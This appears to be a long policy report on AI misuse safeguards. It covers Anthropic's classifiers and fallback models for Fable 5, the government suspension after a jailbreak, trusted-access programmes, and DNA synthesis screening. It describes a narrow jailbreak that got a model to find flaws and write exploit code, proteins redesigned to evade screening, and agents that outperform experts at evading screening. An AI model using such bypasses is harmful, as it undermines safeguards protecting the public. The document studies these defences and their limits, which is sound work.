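Each filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system. Anthropic first writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, describing which content to allow and which to block. It then prepares training examples that follow the rules, trains the classifier on them, and tests whether it catches harmful requests and withstands attempts to get round it. If the classifier blocks too many harmless requests, Anthropic rewrites the rules and repeats the process. When it did this for biology in the summer of 2026, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, which describe harmless uses in detail.

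The method goes back to *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper Anthropic published in early 2025. A language model wrote the training examples from the rules and varied their wording, style and language. One classifier then read the requests, and another read the answers as the model produced them, so it could stop an answer partway through. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated attacks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures are dated, since both the classifiers and the attacks have changed a great deal. The extra refusals were few partly because the rules covered a narrow set of questions about weapons, and rules that cover most of biology will catch far more ordinary work.

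Anthropic must also decide how suspicious a request has to look before the classifier blocks it. Suppose that p is the probability that a request is harmful, h is the harm that an answer would then be expected to cause, and c is the cost of blocking a harmless request. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × h > (1 − p) × c

If h is a million times c, the classifier should block any request with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful. Almost everything it blocks will then be harmless, even though it is working as intended.

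Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. In an invented example, 100 of every 10 million biology requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 false alarms for each real threat.

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests the "safety margin". According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin limits the damage from jailbreaks because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak, unlike a universal one, obtains only one specific kind of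 dangerous help.

### What happens when a classifier fires

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, this fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. By August, blocked biology requests went to its successor, Claude Opus 5. The same happens to requests that look like distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

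With the fallback, a false alarm matters less, because a student with a harmless question still gets a good answer. That lowers c and helps to justify a wider margin. But the fallback also lowers h, which now counts only the extra harm that Fable's answer could do beyond the fallback model's. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This claim covers one model at one time, and the fallback models keep improving. By November, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards was within three points of Mythos 5.2 on the protein-design test mentioned in the previous section. Sending a request to a weaker model will therefore protect less and less unless that model has strong filters of its own.

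Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored less than a point below Mythos 5.2, well within the test's margin of error. These averages are a poor guide to the filters' effect on any one profession. A programmer might go weeks without seeing a fallback, while a biologist at launch would have seen one on almost every work question.

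A classifier can also miss an attack that someone spreads over many innocent-looking requests. To look for such patterns, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, even for business customers who normally had stricter terms. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Customers disliked the rule. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure, and it let eligible businesses use Fable with no retention until the system was ready. This presumably meant giving up most of its ability to review those businesses' past requests.

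### Almost all biology blocked

At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier caught far more than the advanced research that worried Anthropic. It sent almost all biology questions to Opus 4.8, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

Anthropic knew that this was too broad. It said the alternative was to hold Fable back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter, which would have delayed the model for everyone, including programmers. Releasing it sooner was a reasonable trade for the public as a whole, but biologists bore most of the burden. The launch announcement also advertised the model's achievements in drug design and genomics, which the public version's filters would have kept most buyers from repeating. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. Within days of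 the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the safeguards too broad.

A more precise filter is hard to build because dangerous and beneficial research often involve the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can describe a dangerous project as vaccine or drug research, and a classifier that reads only the text has little information to tell the difference.

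On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one trained on the rewritten rules. The company said biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now explain laboratory results, teach biology and support doctors with clinical questions, but it still handed over anything Anthropic considered dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported both the drop in blocked requests and the continuing bar on dual-use work.

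It is unclear whether the 85% drop applies to all biology fallbacks. If it does, at least 85 of every 100 requests blocked at launch concerned material that Anthropic was willing to let Fable handle two months later. But in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the drop more narrowly, as 85% for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. On that reading, the figure doesn't measure how often the filter still stopped researchers.

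Anthropic published no matching figure for harmful requests that the classifier missed. It said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic's explanation mentions both a classifier that draws finer distinctions and a change in where the boundary sits, either of which would reduce false alarms. Without a figure for missed requests, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better separating safe requests from dangerous ones and how much came from accepting more risk. The added danger was probably small, since most of the newly allowed questions were about everyday health and schoolwork. The same assurance would be much weaker if Anthropic loosened its restrictions on virology.

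Later that month Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted one-year subscriptions to scientists. It said in the same announcement that researchers in biology and chemistry would still have to use Opus models for now.

### Access for vetted biologists

Trusted access deals with the problem by taking into account who is asking. Suppose again that a filter should block any request with more than a one in a million chance of being harmful. A virology question from an anonymous user might have a one in 100,000 chance, and the same question from a laboratory that the developer has vetted might have a one in 10 million chance (again, the figures are invented). The filter should then block the first request and allow the second. Because the wording is identical, a classifier that uses only the wording could not do this, however much it was improved.

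At the launch in June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers from a range of life science organisations a version with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cyber filters in place. This plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic runs in partnership with the US government and whose first participants had joined by late August. The access announced in September was slightly more restricted than originally planned. Participants would use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, rather than with no biology safeguards, and all its other safeguards would stay on. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with looser biology filters than the public versions. By November, life scientists could apply through it for Mythos 5.2.

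Anthropic's announcements say who the programme is for but not what an applicant has to prove. The company's staff checked an organisation's legitimacy, security and compliance before exempting it from Anthropic's older classifiers, and the new programme may well use similar checks.

OpenAI is more specific about what it considers when institutions apply to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It looks at their governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use of the model. The program is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they have to ask their account representative for an application form. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block material associated with making weapons or with other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to watch for abuse. OpenAI acknowledges that its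 ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Like the older exemptions, both programmes probably suit large institutions better than individual scientists. Access also depends on nationality. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a virologist in Germany had to use an Opus model, whatever her credentials. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners.

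Vetting can't guarantee that an approved user is safe, because a respected laboratory can employ a dangerous person. This is a good reason to keep monitoring approved users and to keep the weapons filters on for them. Those filters hinder legitimate biologists much less than the broad filters do, since few biologists need help building a weapon.

Trusted access for cyber work developed earlier, with Claude Mythos Preview, and the government became involved because of the cyber side of Fable 5.

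### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's role, and the order is the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

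The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

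Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the bypass was narrow, and that models already on the market could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would in effect stop all new releases by the leading developers, since none of them can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic had made the same admission when it launched Fable.

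Anthropic's later tests supported the claim about other models. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code. The bypass therefore seems to have added little or no marginal risk. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the demonstration code. However, it also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

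The government had some reason to be nervous. Someone had found a bypass by the third day after the release, and a narrow bypass might lead to a broader one. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak for the cyber filters, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Officials may also have had information they didn't share.

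Even so, the order was a poor fit for the reported problem. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign one, but the order would not have affected Americans if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which already had fewer cyber filters to bypass. The most likely explanation is that the government used export controls because they were readily available, and that their focus on foreigners determined what the order covered.

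### How the suspension ended

Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating with the government and training another classifier. The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 even though it has fewer filters, which makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

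At the same time, Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also committed to quickly reporting serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to providing staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this formalised what Anthropic already did, since the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

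In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but told CyberScoop that the government's recent record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking."

In September, Anthropic began letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, which it had previously blocked, but not to write code that exploits them. This and other refinements cut cyber-filter interruptions in an average session of Claude Code, its programming tool, by around 60%. Finding flaws had been the main behaviour in Amazon's report, so less than three months after the order, the public could openly do much of what had prompted it. The change is consistent with Anthropic's argument in June that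 this was routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It also suggests that the margin had been wide enough to cause problems of its own, because people could present a breach of it as a breach of something more important.

### Who should be able to stop a release

Part of the dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone acts. Developers and governments had no common scale, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

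- How far does it take a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How little skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first question and probably low on the second. An agreed scale could have narrowed the argument in June, when Anthropic and the government seem to have agreed that a bypass existed but not on how much it mattered. The scale's weakness is that the companies drafting it sell the models, so they have an interest in low scores. A government that had to act on the scores would want its own people to assign them.

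A scale would not settle who can stop a release, or under what rules. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order met none of those conditions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a fuller plan in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, which would let it step in earlier than the power over releases that Anthropic had supported in June. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general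 pause in AI development.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out their competitors. The charge is plausible on cost, because a company of Anthropic's size can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But the plan would also bind Anthropic. Without such a law, the government issued its June order against one company's models, in a letter that gave few reasons, while models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale.

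More testing before release might not have prevented that dispute, since American and British officials and private organisations had already tested Fable's safeguards. It would have helped more if a law had required the government to put its evidence in writing, compare the model with others on the market and let the developer respond before the order took effect. But this takes time, and in a real emergency officials would want to act first and explain afterwards. A workable law would probably need a temporary emergency power with a deadline for producing the evidence.

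## Biological design tools and the screening of DNA orders

Biologists use AI models trained on proteins and DNA rather than ordinary text. Conversation filters, like those on the general-purpose model Claude Fable 5, do little to control these biological design tools, many of which anyone can download. Much of the effort to prevent their misuse therefore goes into a later step, when someone orders the DNA that a design calls for.

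### How design tools differ from chatbots

A biological design tool takes a biological sequence, a structure or a desired property and returns a prediction or a new sequence, whereas a chatbot answers questions in words. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape. ESM3 generates new proteins. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all branches of life, can generate stretches of DNA a million letters long.

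The users of biological design tools are mainly researchers who already know what they want to design and have a laboratory to test it in. The tools save them much trial and error. Chan and colleagues report that proteins designed with one tool, AlphaProteo, bound their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. Scientists also used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory.

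A novice would gain much less, because a sequence is useless to someone who can't make it, test it or tell a good design from a bad one. The worry is therefore that design tools might help a few skilled people make something worse than what exists in nature. This is closer to the concern behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold than to the one tested in the trials with beginners. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which anyone used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. They add that a novel sequence is not necessarily dangerous, since a pathogen needs several other traits to cause large-scale harm.

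The distinction between tools for experts and chatbots for the public is becoming less clear. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bind 14 targets, and that RAND researchers are studying whether AI agents lower the expertise needed to use such methods.

Chatbot safeguards work poorly for biological design tools because they depend on language. A chatbot can refuse a request that reveals a harmful purpose, but a protein sequence doesn't show what it is for, and a vaccine developer may submit the same one as an attacker. Refusals are a poor measure of risk even when a chatbot designs the proteins. In SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark cited by Chan and colleagues, a language model's tendency to refuse barely predicted how risky its protein sequences were.

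Developers also release many of these tools without restriction. An analysis of 1,107 tools from 76 countries examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, and it found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. Researchers at six universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

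### NTI's framework for managed access

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, 2026) proposes matching access to risk. It sorts tools into four levels by how much they could help someone misuse biology. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

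The framework also allows wider access to models through an application programming interface (API) than by download. With an API, the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests, so the developer can watch for unusual activity and cut people off. Someone who downloads a full model can modify it, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
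|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

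To establish that a user is legitimate, a developer would check the user's email address or phone number and their affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To accept that the user has a reason, it would confirm their identity through a call or an official document and look for publications or other links to science. For a specific project, it would also check the plans, for example by reading a grant document or contacting a colleague.

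These checks conflict with usual scientific practice, in which most journals and many funders expect researchers to share data and tools openly so that others can check and extend the results. Carter and Butchello count peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access, but a reviewer would still have to apply. Tests of legitimacy also tend to favour people at well-known, wealthy institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said some scientists might withhold their names for fear that their research interests would make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts.

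Carter and Butchello reply that open tools are less accessible than they look, because running one takes computing power and technical skill. A well-designed API could let a small laboratory use a model it could not run itself. This is a good answer for people who only want to use a tool, but less so for those who want to study or rebuild it. Whoever offers the API also has to pay for computers and for staff to check users, which is hard for a university group whose members leave every few years.

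The greater difficulty is that developers would assign the levels themselves, and Carter and Butchello say there is no established method for assigning them. For example, a general genome model such as Evo 2 would belong at level 2 if it had no laboratory validation, but the working viruses described above are a form of validation, which is a reason to place it higher. At either level, the framework would require at least an identity check before anyone received the full model, but Evo 2's parameters are already public and its developers can't take them back.

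### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

The developers of Evo 2 instead designed its training data to exclude the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, so that the model would contain little information about them. Some developers of language models filter their training data for the same reason. Unlike monitoring through an API, this safeguard remains in place when someone downloads the model.

Further training can partly undo the exclusion, however. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. The study tested only one kind of prediction, on a computer, so it is weak evidence about whether the model could design a working virus. Such training requires suitable data and technical skill, but many ordinary users of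 a genome model have both.

ESM3's developers also removed sensitive sequences from its training data, yet red teamers got the model to reconstruct hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts. Those proteins were already known, so the result matters mainly as evidence that a model can infer some of what its developers left out.

Excluding data still makes misuse slower and more expensive, and it deters people who would not know how to retrain a model, but it also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers. The safeguard would be stronger if the excluded data were hard to obtain, so some researchers want to restrict the data itself. According to Owens, a RAND report of August 2026 recommends protecting both biological tools and datasets, and its lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. Tiered access could work for measurements nobody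 has published yet, but it can do little about genomes that have been in public databases for years.

### How companies check DNA orders

To use a genetic sequence designed on a computer, someone has to turn it into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company that makes DNA to specification. This gives the company a chance to stop a dangerous project, whether the idea came from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook.

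*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of DNA orders to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Within a few years, private groups had written screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

Companies check both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If there is a match, the company checks the customer more closely rather than refusing automatically, because laboratories that develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need some of these sequences. Carter and Butchello say that suppliers often ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello's own framework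 requires less than this, even for the riskiest AI tools. The stricter checks on DNA orders make sense because the company is supplying a physical ingredient.

Screening works best when a dangerous order resembles a sequence already in the database. Design tools can produce proteins that have the same function as natural ones but noticeably different sequences, so a team led by Microsoft tested whether screening software would still recognise them.

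### Microsoft's test of screening software

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI software to redesign proteins of concern. They then ran the redesigned sequences through the screening tools that DNA companies use. The tools could not detect them reliably, and thousands got through. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to test the tools and develop corrections.

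After the update, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. The researchers identified these sequences using computer predictions of which redesigned proteins were most likely to work like the originals, and it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality. If most would not work, the original gap was less dangerous than it appears from the number of missed sequences. If the predictions wrongly dismissed some that would work, the 97% figure is too favourable.

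A 3% miss rate would still be a considerable deterrent, because a single flagged order can lead a company to investigate the customer. If misses were independent, someone who ordered two such sequences would have about a 0.1% chance of both escaping notice. That assumption is doubtful, because software that misses one unusual design may well miss a similar one. The 3% rate also applies only where companies have installed the update.

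The researchers withheld their riskiest data and tools from open publication. They arranged tiered access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, one of the cases on which Carter and Butchello modelled their framework. This let other specialists check the work without making public the sequences that had evaded the screening software.

One correction won't be enough, because the design tools keep improving. Chan and colleagues report that on ABC-Bench, a set of biosecurity tasks for AI agents, every language model tested did better than the median expert at evading screening. As with the similar test that Anthropic plans to drop, a good score doesn't prove that the designs would work. Outside scientists commenting on the Microsoft study for the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly invented proteins are harmful would be a major challenge.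 Software that could do this would screen orders by what the protein does instead of what it resembles, but predicting function is much harder than finding a match.

### Funding rules and unfinished laws

The United States has the most detailed rules, but they are conditions on research funding and don't cover the whole market. A framework from April 2024 required federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed screening standards. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

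NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that a new U.S. policy will require scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more DNA or RNA letters, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. After a violation, a researcher's institution can lose its funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The requirements come in gradually and take full effect in October 2027.

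Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everybody, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding from Congress.

Two bills would go further. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, followed in August. Both went to committee. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers, and to pass it early in the term that begins in January 2027.

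The bills have unusual support from the businesses they affect. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Manufacturers that already screen orders would no longer have to compete with firms that save money by not screening. AI companies would also benefit, because less would depend on their own filters if DNA orders were reliably checked.

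The European Union and the United Kingdom have done less to make screening compulsory. The European Commission included gene synthesis screening in a biotechnology bill, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), but such a bill becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. Earlier in 2026, the newsletter The Counterfactual found that no country had passed a law requiring suppliers to screen orders or check customers, and called voluntary compliance inconsistent.

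Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening to other countries faster than a treaty would, because foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep access to American customers. Large exporters are more likely to do this than firms that sell only at home.

### What guarding the physical step can achieve

Unlike safeguards on AI models, DNA screening still works after a model's parameters have leaked or its developer has published them. It also applies to people who have got past a chatbot's filter and to those who never used AI.

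How much protection screening gives depends on how many suppliers take part. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second goal applied only to companies that screen, meeting both targets exactly would leave 28% of companies either not screening or failing the tests. An attacker would look for those companies, so the weakest suppliers matter more than the average. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through.

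Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, also weaken the checkpoint, because no outside company needs to see the order. The new American policy requires the machines it covers to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the requirement applies only to new machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the policy. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use.

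Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, so screening closes only one route. Kevin Esvelt, who has long argued that AI makes pandemics easier to cause, expects the policy to make misuse harder, though he thinks some of its key terms are vague.

The clearest limit of screening is that it was never likely to stop a state weapons programme, because a government can make its own DNA or order it through an institution that would pass any customer check. Screening offers most protection against individuals and small groups who depend on commercial suppliers. Against states, vaccines and prepared hospitals are more useful, because they reduce the damage however the attacker obtained the pathogen. Gronvall wants more money spent on them, and Owens notes that RAND's report treats public health preparedness as a deterrent as well as a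 response.

### The case for attention to accidents

Customer checks assess whether a buyer's purpose is legitimate, but they reveal much less about whether the buyer can handle the material safely. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026) argues that debate about AI and biology has focused on deliberate attacks and should cover accidents more. AI lets more people attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that work partly outside the usual safety rules. GovAI calls them "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are harmless or unclear.

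Newcomers can raise the risk of an accidental outbreak even if nobody wants to cause harm. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 laboratories handle dangerous material, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that causes an outbreak. On average, there will be one such accident every ten years. If another 1,000 laboratories start similar work and each is five times as likely to have an accident, the average rises to six every ten years.

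Whether laboratory accidents deserve as much attention as attacks depends on how bad they could be. GovAI says that accidents are frequent but usually minor, while misuse is rarer and often more severe, and it presents biosafety as a foundation for measures against attacks rather than a substitute. However, an accidental release of a pathogen that spreads easily could kill as many people as a deliberate one, so the low average toll of accidents isn't enough to justify giving them less attention. Some safety measures also guard against misuse. Tracking dangerous materials helps prevent both theft and accidental exposure, and safety inspections can uncover concealed work.

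GovAI proposes a shared register of accidents and near misses involving AI, and containment standards for automated laboratories, including rules for when an experiment must stop for human review. It also asks insurers, funders and investors to consider a laboratory's safety standards. Its most direct addition to NTI's framework would be to require users of the riskiest AI models to show a biosafety certificate or similar assurance. This would catch a well-meaning but careless laboratory that passes every check on its identity and purpose. But the laboratories GovAI most wants to bring under supervision may be the least able to pay for certification. Unless funders cover the cost, some may turn to open tools that require no certificate.

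## Tests of cyberattack ability, with people and without

Researchers can't let volunteers make a real pathogen to test whether a chatbot helps people build biological weapons, so they use substitutes such as written plans and harmless materials. A cyberattack consists of commands and code, so testers can build a private network and run a complete attack on it.

A model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, so the user's skill matters less than in biology, and a test without people can come closer to a real attack. Two RAND studies, one with people and one without, used the same challenges and reached very different results.

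### RAND's trial with 157 people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomized controlled trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Some of the 157 participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, including some experience of cybersecurity. Half could use AI models and half could not. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

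Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks making up a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of participants who finished by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant.

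Even a gain of 18 points can easily arise by chance in a trial of this size. Suppose, using invented figures, that each group had 40 novices, and that 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The 95% interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. The difference between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of two such estimates. As in the eight-week laboratory trial, so few people finished the harder tasks that the results show little about uplift.

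AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the models gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than they improved performance at every step. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, more people in the AI group started the tasks. If the effect is real, AI may increase the number of people who attempt an attack as well as their chance of success.

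Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. Because the comparison includes only people who finished, it would understate the time saved if AI enabled some slower people to finish.

Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models and their safeguards together, as RAND's earlier study of biological attack plans did.

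### The same challenges without the participants

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study in which researchers gave the same challenges to AI agents. They used Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

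The researchers' instructions to the agents contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and a person stepped in only occasionally, when a process got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what both novices and fairly technical people had failed to do with 2025 chatbots.

Both the models and the way of using them had changed, and the study can't separate their effects. Someone using a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the commands and describe what went wrong, while an agent runs the commands and reads the error messages itself. In the computer-based biology study, novices often scored lower than the models they were using. An agent avoids that kind of loss because it doesn't rely on a person to carry out the steps.

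The retest had no new human participants, so it is indirect evidence about novices. The instructions were simple enough that the lack of participants probably matters little for these challenges. Sperisen and colleagues also conclude that unskilled people can already break into many unpatched systems, or will do so very soon. That is a larger inference, because the challenges were passive targets with a flaw for the agent to find, while a real attacker has to choose a target and may have to avoid being noticed.

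One agent also used progress that a different model had left on a target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a danger for organisations that only partly repair their systems after an attack. It also affects testing, because a model can get credit for another model's work if testers don't restore the target between runs.

### Cyber ranges

The RAND challenges are small compared with AISI's cyber ranges. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of computers, services and flaws, which experts arrange into a chain of attack steps. The attack begins after the intruder has a foothold in the network. The model has to plan, complete each step and recover from mistakes without human help.

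Testers also set a token budget, which limits how long a model can work. Tokens are the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes. A model may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so testers repeat the exercise and report how many attempts succeeded.

AISI's first two ranges were "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run reached step 22.

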